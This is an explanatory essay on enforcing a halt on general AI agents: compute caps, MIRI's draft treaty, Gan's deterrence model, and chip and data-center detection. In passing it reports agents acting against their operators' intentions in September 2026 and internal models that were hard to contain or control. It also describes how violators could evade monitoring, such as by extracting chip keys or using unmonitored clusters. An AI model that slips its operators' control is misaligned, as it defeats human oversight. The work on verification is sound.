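# Narrow AI for defense and verification during a halt on general agents

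## What a halt would forbid and what counts as a bounded system

A halt on general AI agents is an enforced stop to building more capable ones. A general agent is an AI system that works across many fields and chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. Countries could agree on a halt together, or a single state, company or coalition that is ahead in AI (the leading actor) could try to use its lead to enforce one. Either way, someone has to find hidden chips, check what the known chips are doing, look into research programmes, and protect software and public health from people who already have capable AI and ignore the rules. AI could do part of this work, but how much it can do without general agents is an open question. The candidates are bounded systems, which are either models trained for one task or general models that ordinary software calls only for set subtasks.

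No government has imposed a halt. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law that would slow frontier development, and repeated that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar answered that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that argues for a halt, distinguishes the halt from the "off switch", the technical and legal infrastructure that would make halting possible. MIRI's *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends building the off switch even where there is no will to halt. Most of the bounded systems discussed here are part of that infrastructure, so they could be useful well before anyone decides to halt.

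### Training, inference and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Whereas programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program, training sets these weights automatically. A computer feeds the network an example, scores the result, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives the example of image recognition, where the network assigns a probability to each possible label and training raises the probability of the right one. Developers usually start with one long run on general data (pre-training) and then do shorter runs that shape the model's behaviour or add a skill (post-training).

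Inference is the use of a finished model without changing its weights. It happens when a chatbot answers a question and when an agent works overnight on a piece of software. A better prompt changes the answer without changing the model.

Compute is the computing power that either activity uses. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do as many.

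The most important fact for a halt is that training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about one terabyte and fit on a hard drive from an electronics shop. Training at the frontier is therefore a large industrial undertaking that other states have some hope of noticing, whereas running a trained model is not.

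### Two readings of a halt

Companies already sell general agents, and people rely on them. Part of the current alarm comes from incidents in September 2026 in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended. Anyone designing a halt that starts now therefore has to decide how to treat existing agents.

A halt could mean either a capability freeze or agent withdrawal. A capability freeze would forbid training more capable general models but leave today's models in service, including as agents. More than two dozen researchers proposed a version of this in October 2026. Two of them described it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* as about ten years without new frontier models, enforced by chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Agent withdrawal would also ban autonomous use. Models might remain as components or advisers,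 but nobody could give one a goal and let it work out the steps.

Most drafts assume a freeze, and Barnett explains why. His regime permits inference on existing models because he judges that they are not "catastrophically dangerous", a term that covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, he argues, limiting training is no longer enough. Authorities would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters, either by detecting forbidden uses or by ensuring that chips run only approved models. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. Like agent withdrawal, this fallback requires authorities to be able to see what people do with finished models, but it could still permit agents, since an approved model could be one.

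The choice between the readings depends partly on how capable today's models are, and that is changing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by much. Less than a year later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A model that automates AI research clearly meets Barnett's definition. In August 2026 Barnett still placed existing models on the safe side of his line, but they seem close to it, and someone who drew the line slightly lower would already have to give up the plain freeze.

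Several conclusions about bounded systems depend on which reading applies.

Whether a halt freezes general agents or withdraws them most directly affects how much defenders must rely on bounded systems. Under a freeze, a defender whose limited tools keep missing flaws in a program can use an existing agent to check the same code. Bounded systems then only have to be good enough that people prefer them where an agent would be risky or hard to audit. Under withdrawal, the only fallback is human staff, so making up for any shortfall in the bounded systems takes more people or more time.

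Inspectors would need to tell training from inference to police a freeze, but policing withdrawal would require them to tell one kind of inference from another, on hardware that may fit in a single rack.

Withdrawal would also affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. A criminal group with a few chips and a downloaded model would keep its agent, while people who obey the law would give theirs up. This is a real argument against withdrawal, or at least for exempting defenders, but an exemption would bring back much of the autonomous use that the rule was meant to remove.

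The choice of regime does not affect measurements of a given tool. For example, a detector that flags one in a hundred permitted jobs as a violation has a 1% false alarm rate under either regime.

AI systems could also keep improving during a freeze. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute alone would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Aguirre describes how developers get more out of a finished model without further training, by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer, or adding scaffolding, the code that links one model call to the next. An agent built in the fifth year of a freeze, using a model trained before it began, could be much more capable than any system that ran on the first day.

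### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre has given the most explicit account of why agents deserve separate treatment. He thinks the danger is most acute in systems that combine three properties: autonomy, or acting independently; generality, or having a broad scope and adapting to new tasks; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive work. Many familiar systems have only one or two of these. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold is expert at predicting the shapes of proteins but can't do other tasks. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was general, but Aguirre rated it weak in autonomy and below expert level in competence. He argues that combining all three properties is what makes people so effective, and that it would let software replace them wholesale. Such software would also be hard to predict, because it is difficult to foresee even what kinds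 of things a general system will do.

He turns this into graded rules. A system strong in two of the properties would need registration before training and an approved safety case, with independent audits, before deployment. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and guarantees of control before use. He would prohibit any system that exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation until states agree internationally to lift the cap. His training cap is a thousand times higher than the one MIRI's team proposes, though both want to stop short of superintelligence.

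He wants tool AI built instead, by which he means AI that people use and keep under control, not AI that escapes their control and competes with them or takes their place. Tool AI need not be narrow and may combine narrow models with general ones at about human level, provided that control is guaranteed. Guaranteeing control requires people to stay closely involved and make the important decisions. It also requires something to limit the system's range of action where it acts alone, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure, as engineers supply for aircraft. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that software has a stated property, is one possible source of such assurance.

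Nobody can yet supply a figure of that kind for the inside of a large neural network, but supplying one for a short piece of ordinary software wrapped around the network is much more realistic.

### One bug, three grades of system

Suppose a program receives messages over a network and copies each one into a block of memory with room for 256 characters. The programmer forgot to check the length, so a longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the message carefully can take over the machine. Three grades of AI system could find this flaw, in quite different ways.

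A narrow system is a model trained for one task. To build one that detects software flaws, developers would collect many thousands of functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program), label each as flawed or sound, and train a classifier on them. The classifier takes in one function and returns the probability that it is flawed, say 0.93. It cannot explain that number, write a repair or look at another file. A programmer reviews the functions that score high, discards the false alarms and fixes the real flaws.

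A fixed pipeline is a set sequence of steps that calls an existing general model for defined subtasks and doesn't let it choose actions outside them. For example, ordinary code splits a program into functions and prompts the model with each one in turn, always asking whether any input can make the function write past the end of its memory. If the answer is yes, the code requests such an input from the model, runs the function on it in a sealed test machine and records whether the function crashes. After a crash, the code requests a repair, reruns the tests and queues the result for a programmer to accept or reject. The model supplies the answer, the test input and the repair, while the code determines which function comes next, how to handle each reply and when to stop. If a reply contained a request to open a network connection, nothing would happen, because no step in the sequence carries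 out requests.

A general agent gets the whole program, a command line and an instruction to make the software secure. It picks the files that look suspicious, writes and runs its own tests, installs other tools, and changes its plan when an idea fails. It may notice that a harmless-looking mistake in one file makes the unchecked copy in another file much easier to exploit. The pipeline above would miss that because no step shows the model both files together. The same freedom is useful for attack as well as defence. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* commented that frontier agents can now both discover and exploit flaws in real software, citing the test suites CyberGym and ExploitGym.

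The bounded systems are narrow systems and fixed pipelines. A system's grade depends on whether the model or the surrounding code selects the next action, not on how capable the system is. A fixed pipeline built on a strong model is still bounded, even though it may find far more bugs than an agent built on a weak one.

### The frozen general model

Hardly anyone disputes that the classifier is bounded. The pipeline's status is more disputed, because the model inside it may be the same one the agent uses. Its developers may have frozen its weights to prevent further training, but the model still contains knowledge of chemistry, law and how to write malware. Someone can turn the pipeline into an agent by replacing its fixed sequence with a short loop that prompts the model for the next action and then carries it out.

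Aguirre recommends composite systems in which AI models and traditional software work together in ways people can follow, and he accepts that some components will be opaque. A bug-finding pipeline fits that description well. But he also counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can "easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without much human oversight, and he grants lighter treatment to passive systems only if they would stay passive under modest modification. A current general model does not meet that condition. He also warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Barnett's definition likewise covers both what a model does now and what it could become after modification.

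The case is even harder for outside inspectors. A foreign inspector can confirm that a data center runs a certain approved model without learning whether a pipeline or an agent is calling it. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

The two sides are to some extent judging different objects. One is judging the running pipeline, which is bounded because its possible actions form a short list and a person can read the code that enforces it. The other is judging the file of weights, which is not bounded. An operator who relies on pipelines therefore has to guard the weights as closely as it would guard an agent, and has to convince others that nobody on its own staff is calling the model outside the pipeline. The objection is much weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone who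 wants to build an agent from it already can, and the defender's pipeline adds no danger. It is strongest when the model is secret and more capable than any public one. Whether such tools tend to turn into agents over time, under pressure to get more out of them, is a separate dispute.

### What the MIRI draft would permit

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 provides treaty language against which to check these categories. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the controls. The central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data and allow only techniques from an approved list. Anyone may train any model below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Models from before the agreement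 may keep running, but nobody may give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the team's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The team set the limits below the level at which it expected danger, to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

The chip rule backs up the training rule by requiring any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. On the team's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, chips busy half the time), they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years,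 so someone breaking the rules could reach the forbidden level with a legal cluster, but slowly.

The draft also restricts research, because without effective limits on it, better algorithms would soon undermine the training caps. The restrictions cover methods that make general models more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing would require 10^22, the level that needs no approval, a little over four years later. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take just over one year.

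The draft permits and encourages application-specific research, such as work on diagnostics, drug discovery and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The technical body may make exceptions to the training caps for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director judges safe. An exception can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or give a smaller run a presumption of approval.

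| System | Position under the draft of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| New narrow system, up to 10^22 FLOP | Free to train |
| New narrow system, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, which an exception can make the default |
| New narrow system, above 10^24 FLOP | Only by exception, under oversight |
| Fixed pipeline around an existing general model | Free to run; monitored site if the cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents |
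| The same pipeline, with further training of its model | Up to 10^23 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 |
| Existing general agent | Same terms as the pipeline |
| New general model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft is purely a capability freeze and has no separate category for agents. It regulates the making of models and the location of chips, and it treats an agent running on an old model the same as a pipeline, unless someone uses the agent for forbidden research. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, so the people who maintain a pipeline could keep improving their instructions to the model. It is less clear what other improvements they could make, because the commentary on the research article also counts advances in inference algorithms as progress to restrict. The technical body's research division would have to decide how to distinguish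 improvements to a pipeline from improvements to general AI.

The exceptions help maintain a halt, but they cover some useful tools better than others. The technical body is explicitly required to lead research on tools that check chip use, and member states must support that research. The named exceptions to the training caps do not include software security or biological defence. A small classifier would not need an exception, but a large model trained specifically to find software flaws would have to count among the "other activities deemed safe", which either the United States or China could veto. Each would have reason to veto the other's application, because a model that finds flaws to repair can also be used to find flaws to attack.

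Adding one article to this draft would not be enough to withdraw agents from use. The draft leaves a cluster of sixteen H100s entirely unmonitored, and a cluster that size can already run one of the largest open-weight models as an agent. It has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and those models need about 1,000.

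## What the leading actor must be able to do, and for how long

A halt can fail in five ways. Someone could build a forbidden system at a covert site, meaning an undeclared facility with AI chips. The operator of a declared site could run forbidden training and report it as something innocent. Thieves could copy the leading actor's best model and develop it further. Criminals or a hostile state could do serious damage with existing models, without breaking any training rule. Finally, a government could openly refuse to comply.

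A covert project needs chips, researchers and ideas, so someone has to look for chips and also inspect research.

| How the halt fails | Job | What AI could supply | What only states can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | Find hidden chips; inspect research | Leads from satellite images, trade records and research papers | Intelligence services, entry to suspected sites, protection for informants |
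| Forbidden work at a declared site | Check what known chips do | Classification of jobs from power and network readings | Permanent access, authority to switch chips off |
| Stolen models | Harden software and protect weights | Discovery and repair of flaws | Counter-espionage and prosecution |
| Attack with existing AI | Harden software; guard against biological attack | Repair of flaws, screening of DNA orders, early warning of outbreaks | Public health powers, binding rules for DNA suppliers |
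| Open refusal | Enforce the halt | Estimates of how far the violator has got | Sanctions, export controls, sabotage, force |

AI's share is smaller in the lower rows of the table. In every row it also depends on the last column, because even a very accurate workload classifier is useless to an inspector who can't get into the building. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore describes access in some detail. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Under the draft, if inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to power it down. Scher and colleagues also concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

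All of this has to work on two timescales. The first is breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to produce a prohibited system once the violation starts. Detection, a decision and a response must fit within that time, which most estimates put at months. The second is the length of the halt, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough.

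### Open refusal and the threat of sabotage

The best-known account of how states could stop an open violator relies on deterrence rather than an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it and because, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating. They expect a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state gets close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether that state keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, and a state that knows this may not attempt it.

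Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, physical strikes, and then wider hostilities. They think large projects will stay vulnerable, since building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

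Sabotage doesn't remove the need for the other jobs, though, because a saboteur has to know where the project is and what it is doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and want inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. They suggest AI verifiers that would read a site's code and commands and report only whether it is building a destabilising model. A false alarm does far more harm when the response may be a missile than when it is a second visit from an inspector. Hendrycks and his co-authors also don't expect the standoff to last for decades, whereas the halt in MIRI's draft might need to.

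MIRI's governance team would build similar threats into a treaty. Its post about countries outside the agreement describes moving from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware, and cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea is an awkward precedent because it endured the sanctions and built nuclear weapons. The nuclear record is a failure by the draft's own standard, which is that a breakout to superintelligence cannot be allowed to happen even once.

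### A leader that stops alone

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer reached the frontier. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the frontier of the day. The team said it was unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

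A year later, the first estimate has barely changed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, economist Gan (2026) uses a lead of 4 to 8 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This is also a judgment, not a measurement. But a six-month lead now probably represents more progress than it did in 2025. OpenAI's figures show its pretraining progress accelerating steeply during 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

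However, a rival that is six months behind may take longer than six months to catch up. Gan separates the follower's own research from diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and falls toward zero as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from a halted leader. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's guess that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to overtake a halted leader. Both numbers hold only if diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. In the same model, a follower that learned nothing from the leader and kept pace through its own research would catch up in 6.0 months, which matches MIRI's figure.

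So part of the leader's time depends on how well it keeps secrets. Halving diffusion extends the lead from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, extends it to 13.5. Gan treats diffusion as a steady leak, but the theft of a complete frontier model could erase the lead in a day.

A company that stops alone is weaker still. It can't sanction anyone, and its rivals may be in the same city. Hours after Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over the company's safety limits, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

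In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues instead want the United States to extend its short lead over China, both to buy time and to gain leverage in negotiations. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, but they want work on verification technology to speed up now, because without preparation pacing will not be an option later.

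### The argument over withholding models

Some employees of the leading companies are already arguing for a partial version of a unilateral stop. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. These models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, according to her sources, and many employees no longer believe they can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

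OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply identified the weak point of the idea: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security.

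Both companies have held models back before, with mixed results. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards against the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By September it was selling updated versions of its Mythos line. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over similar worries, then announced a broad release that initially reserved the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. Inc. Russia reported that on November 18 OpenAI disclosed it had temporarily stopped training some systems and had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

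Withholding a model from release does not halt AI development. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that does this keeps improving its AI while outsiders can no longer tell how far ahead it is. Its unreleased weights also become a more valuable target for thieves, and people who defend hospitals or power grids can't use the model unless the company admits them as trusted users.

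### A leader at the head of a coalition

If China joins the coalition, the United States' nearest rival becomes a fellow inspector with its own reasons to watch everyone else. Coalition members can also grant each other access that a leader acting alone could not get by asking. But the United States gives up its lead and exposes some secrets to foreign inspectors, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

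The estimate of a "couple of years" before a third country catches up assumes that nobody enforces the halt outside the pact. MIRI thinks that a coalition could delay outsiders much longer by denying them chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and give its members supervised access to its computing clusters. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. MIRI accepts that outsiders could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage by developing better algorithms, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

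That leaves the members as the main danger, since they would own most of the world's AI chips. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. A state that leaves to race would hardly cooperate, and one that wants to cheat has no reason to announce its withdrawal.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan models this kind of cheating. Two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme one year into the pause, it has the same AI capability as when the pause began but twice the research capacity, or four times if it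 waits two years.

As the follower's capacity grows, the time it needs to overtake the frozen leader falls from 12 months to 8.61 and then to 5.74. The time doesn't fall in proportion to capacity because diffusion, which accounts for most of the follower's early progress, doesn't depend on its chips. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in responding.

The second half of the model estimates how much monitoring would deter cheating. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If a cheating country is caught in time, both race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than the payoff from complying once *p* reaches about 32%.

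If monitoring produces findings at a steady average rate of *m* per month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* has to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher *m*.

Gan sets the cost of detection at 27*m* for each country, where *m* is the average number of findings per month. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 against 1.0), so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

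| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the burden of monitoring that would deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value to either side.

The other two dates come from changing one input each. If the countries also commit to matching safety research and verify it, a catastrophe during the pause becomes about a third less likely in Gan's simulation, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and there is more to spend on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

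Halving the price of monitoring cuts the required window to 3.45 months. From month 31.8, a cheat could then no longer overtake before the pause in the example ends as scheduled at month 36. Cheaper monitoring therefore supports the agreement for as long as the model applies. If the price doubles instead, no agreement can start.

This is the clearest argument in the model for bounded systems, since they might make detection cheaper. How long the agreement lasts also depends on how quickly the leader can restart after a finding. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, only until month 10.9. A fixed delay in confirming an alarm would have the same effect.

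Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. With the risk levels from the scenario he borrows, an agreement at the basic price of monitoring works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Rivals also have less time when their compute is more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, relying on its own research.

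For a halt meant to prevent extinction, I would worry most about how little detection the model requires. At the level that just deters a rational government, a secret programme still has a 68% chance of not being detected in time. Cutting that to 5% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that finds a violation within four months on average, which would cost more than four times what either country would pay in Gan's example. The model also leaves out false alarms, which every real detector produces. In the model, the other side punishes cheating by starting to race again, which is the outcome a halt is supposed to prevent.

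The response window in Gan's model depends on the assumption that the stock of chips grows throughout the pause, which a treaty could change. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap annual chip production. If compute did not grow at all, the window would stop shrinking. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure accounts for the chips the follower adds while catching up.

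### When the threshold itself shrinks

Capping chips does nothing about better algorithms, which Gan's compliant countries do not develop. If research continues anyway, each chip becomes more dangerous.

Scher and colleagues take from past trends that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching the result of a 10^24 FLOP run would take only 10^24/3^*t* FLOP after *t* years. In about 4.2 years, the compute needed would fall from 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban applies, to 10^22 FLOP, the level it allows without approval.

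The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has sixteen H100s. One H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so sixteen of them, busy half the time, do about 2.5 × 10^23 in a year. They would need four years to match a 10^24 FLOP run today. After two years of threefold annual gains, the same capability would take only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the cluster could complete in about five months. With 8-bit arithmetic, which MIRI's team assumes in its own calculation, both times halve.

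The example assumes that the past trend continues under a halt, that the gains reach whoever owns the cluster, and that methods developed on large clusters work as well on sixteen chips. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the draft's research limits are meant to keep the first two from holding. MIRI's team also does not regard today's 10^24 FLOP models as dangerous, which makes the result less alarming.

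Larger sites are more worrying. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took up to 10^26 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at half capacity would need more than six years to match such a run today, but less than nine months after two years of the same gains. Scher and colleagues think sites of 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to find, but are unsure about sites of 1,000. To keep the original level of protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a third of its previous level each year, from sixteen H100s to fewer than two within two years.

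Progress may not be that smooth, either. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and a similar discovery could come with little warning during a halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI-driven research could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

Pachocki has proposed a limit that would not erode in the same way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal reports that companies would agree not to go below a certain value until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. A more efficient algorithm would bring a developer to the limit sooner but would not change the limit itself.

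The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits up text. Perplexity is also much harder to police from a distance. Satellites can spot a large data center, and power meters can show how heavily its chips are being used, but someone has to run the model to measure its perplexity.

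## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

Anyone who assembles a secret cluster has to obtain chips and put them in a building with enough power and cooling, so investigators can trace the chips from the factory or look for the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracing the chips, because only a few companies make them. They argue that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one large one.

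One catalogue of verification methods covers three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. Most of the methods need years of development, but inspectors could start locating chips right away by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

A chip could also report its own location. It would answer signed messages from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. If the owner extracts the key, a machine in the declared building can answer for a chip somewhere else.

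### Records of chips and shipments

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a system that would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. They think this is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Comparing serial numbers at the factory with those in the data center requires only an ordinary database, not AI.

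Chips already sold are harder to trace. Invoices, customs declarations and company registers contain inconsistent spellings of names and vague descriptions of servers, and often list a reseller as the buyer. A narrow model can estimate the probability that two entries refer to the same company or shipment. Another can learn normal trade patterns and flag exceptions, such as a new trading firm that imports far more servers than its revenue could pay for. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes tracking AI infrastructure roughly as banks watch for money laundering. An investigator still has to find out who is behind the flagged firm and ask to see the chips.

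Record matching works on companies that have no reason to hide. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) combined records from several sources on 403 very large American data centers and checked them against satellite images. Nobody can test the method as reliably on smugglers, because that would require a list of smuggled shipments that included the undetected ones.

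In one known case, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips), according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. In such cases, the factory's records list the right number of chips but the wrong customer. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, leaves smuggled chips out of its totals but cites an estimate of over 100,000 smuggled Nvidia A100s and H100s.

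Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners that Epoch AI has not broken down further, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be about as large as the biggest known AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

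The total number of chips is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates it from company revenue. For Nvidia, it has to assume that hardware makes up somewhere between 95% and 99% of "compute" revenue. An error of four percentage points on 20.2 million chips would be about 800,000 chips. A treaty that opened the factories' records could remove most of that error, but only if governments got access to old records as well as new ones. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal which building they are in.

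### What satellite images show

A very large AI data center looks distinctive from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the signs: a big building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with round fans several feet across. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country, and in hot places like the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors. The report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings.

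Analysts rarely rely on images alone. When Epoch AI cannot find a site in published images, it uses AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address, then returns to the images to date the construction. A general model helps with this search because permits come in many formats and languages, but a fixed pipeline is enough. The model extracts the address, owner and power capacity from one document at a time, and ordinary code compares the results. Estimating the number of chips inside takes more guesswork. For one site, Epoch AI used turbines that appeared to be connected and earlier tweets by Elon Musk to infer that 110,000 Nvidia GPUs were running, according to an entry on its map quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered.

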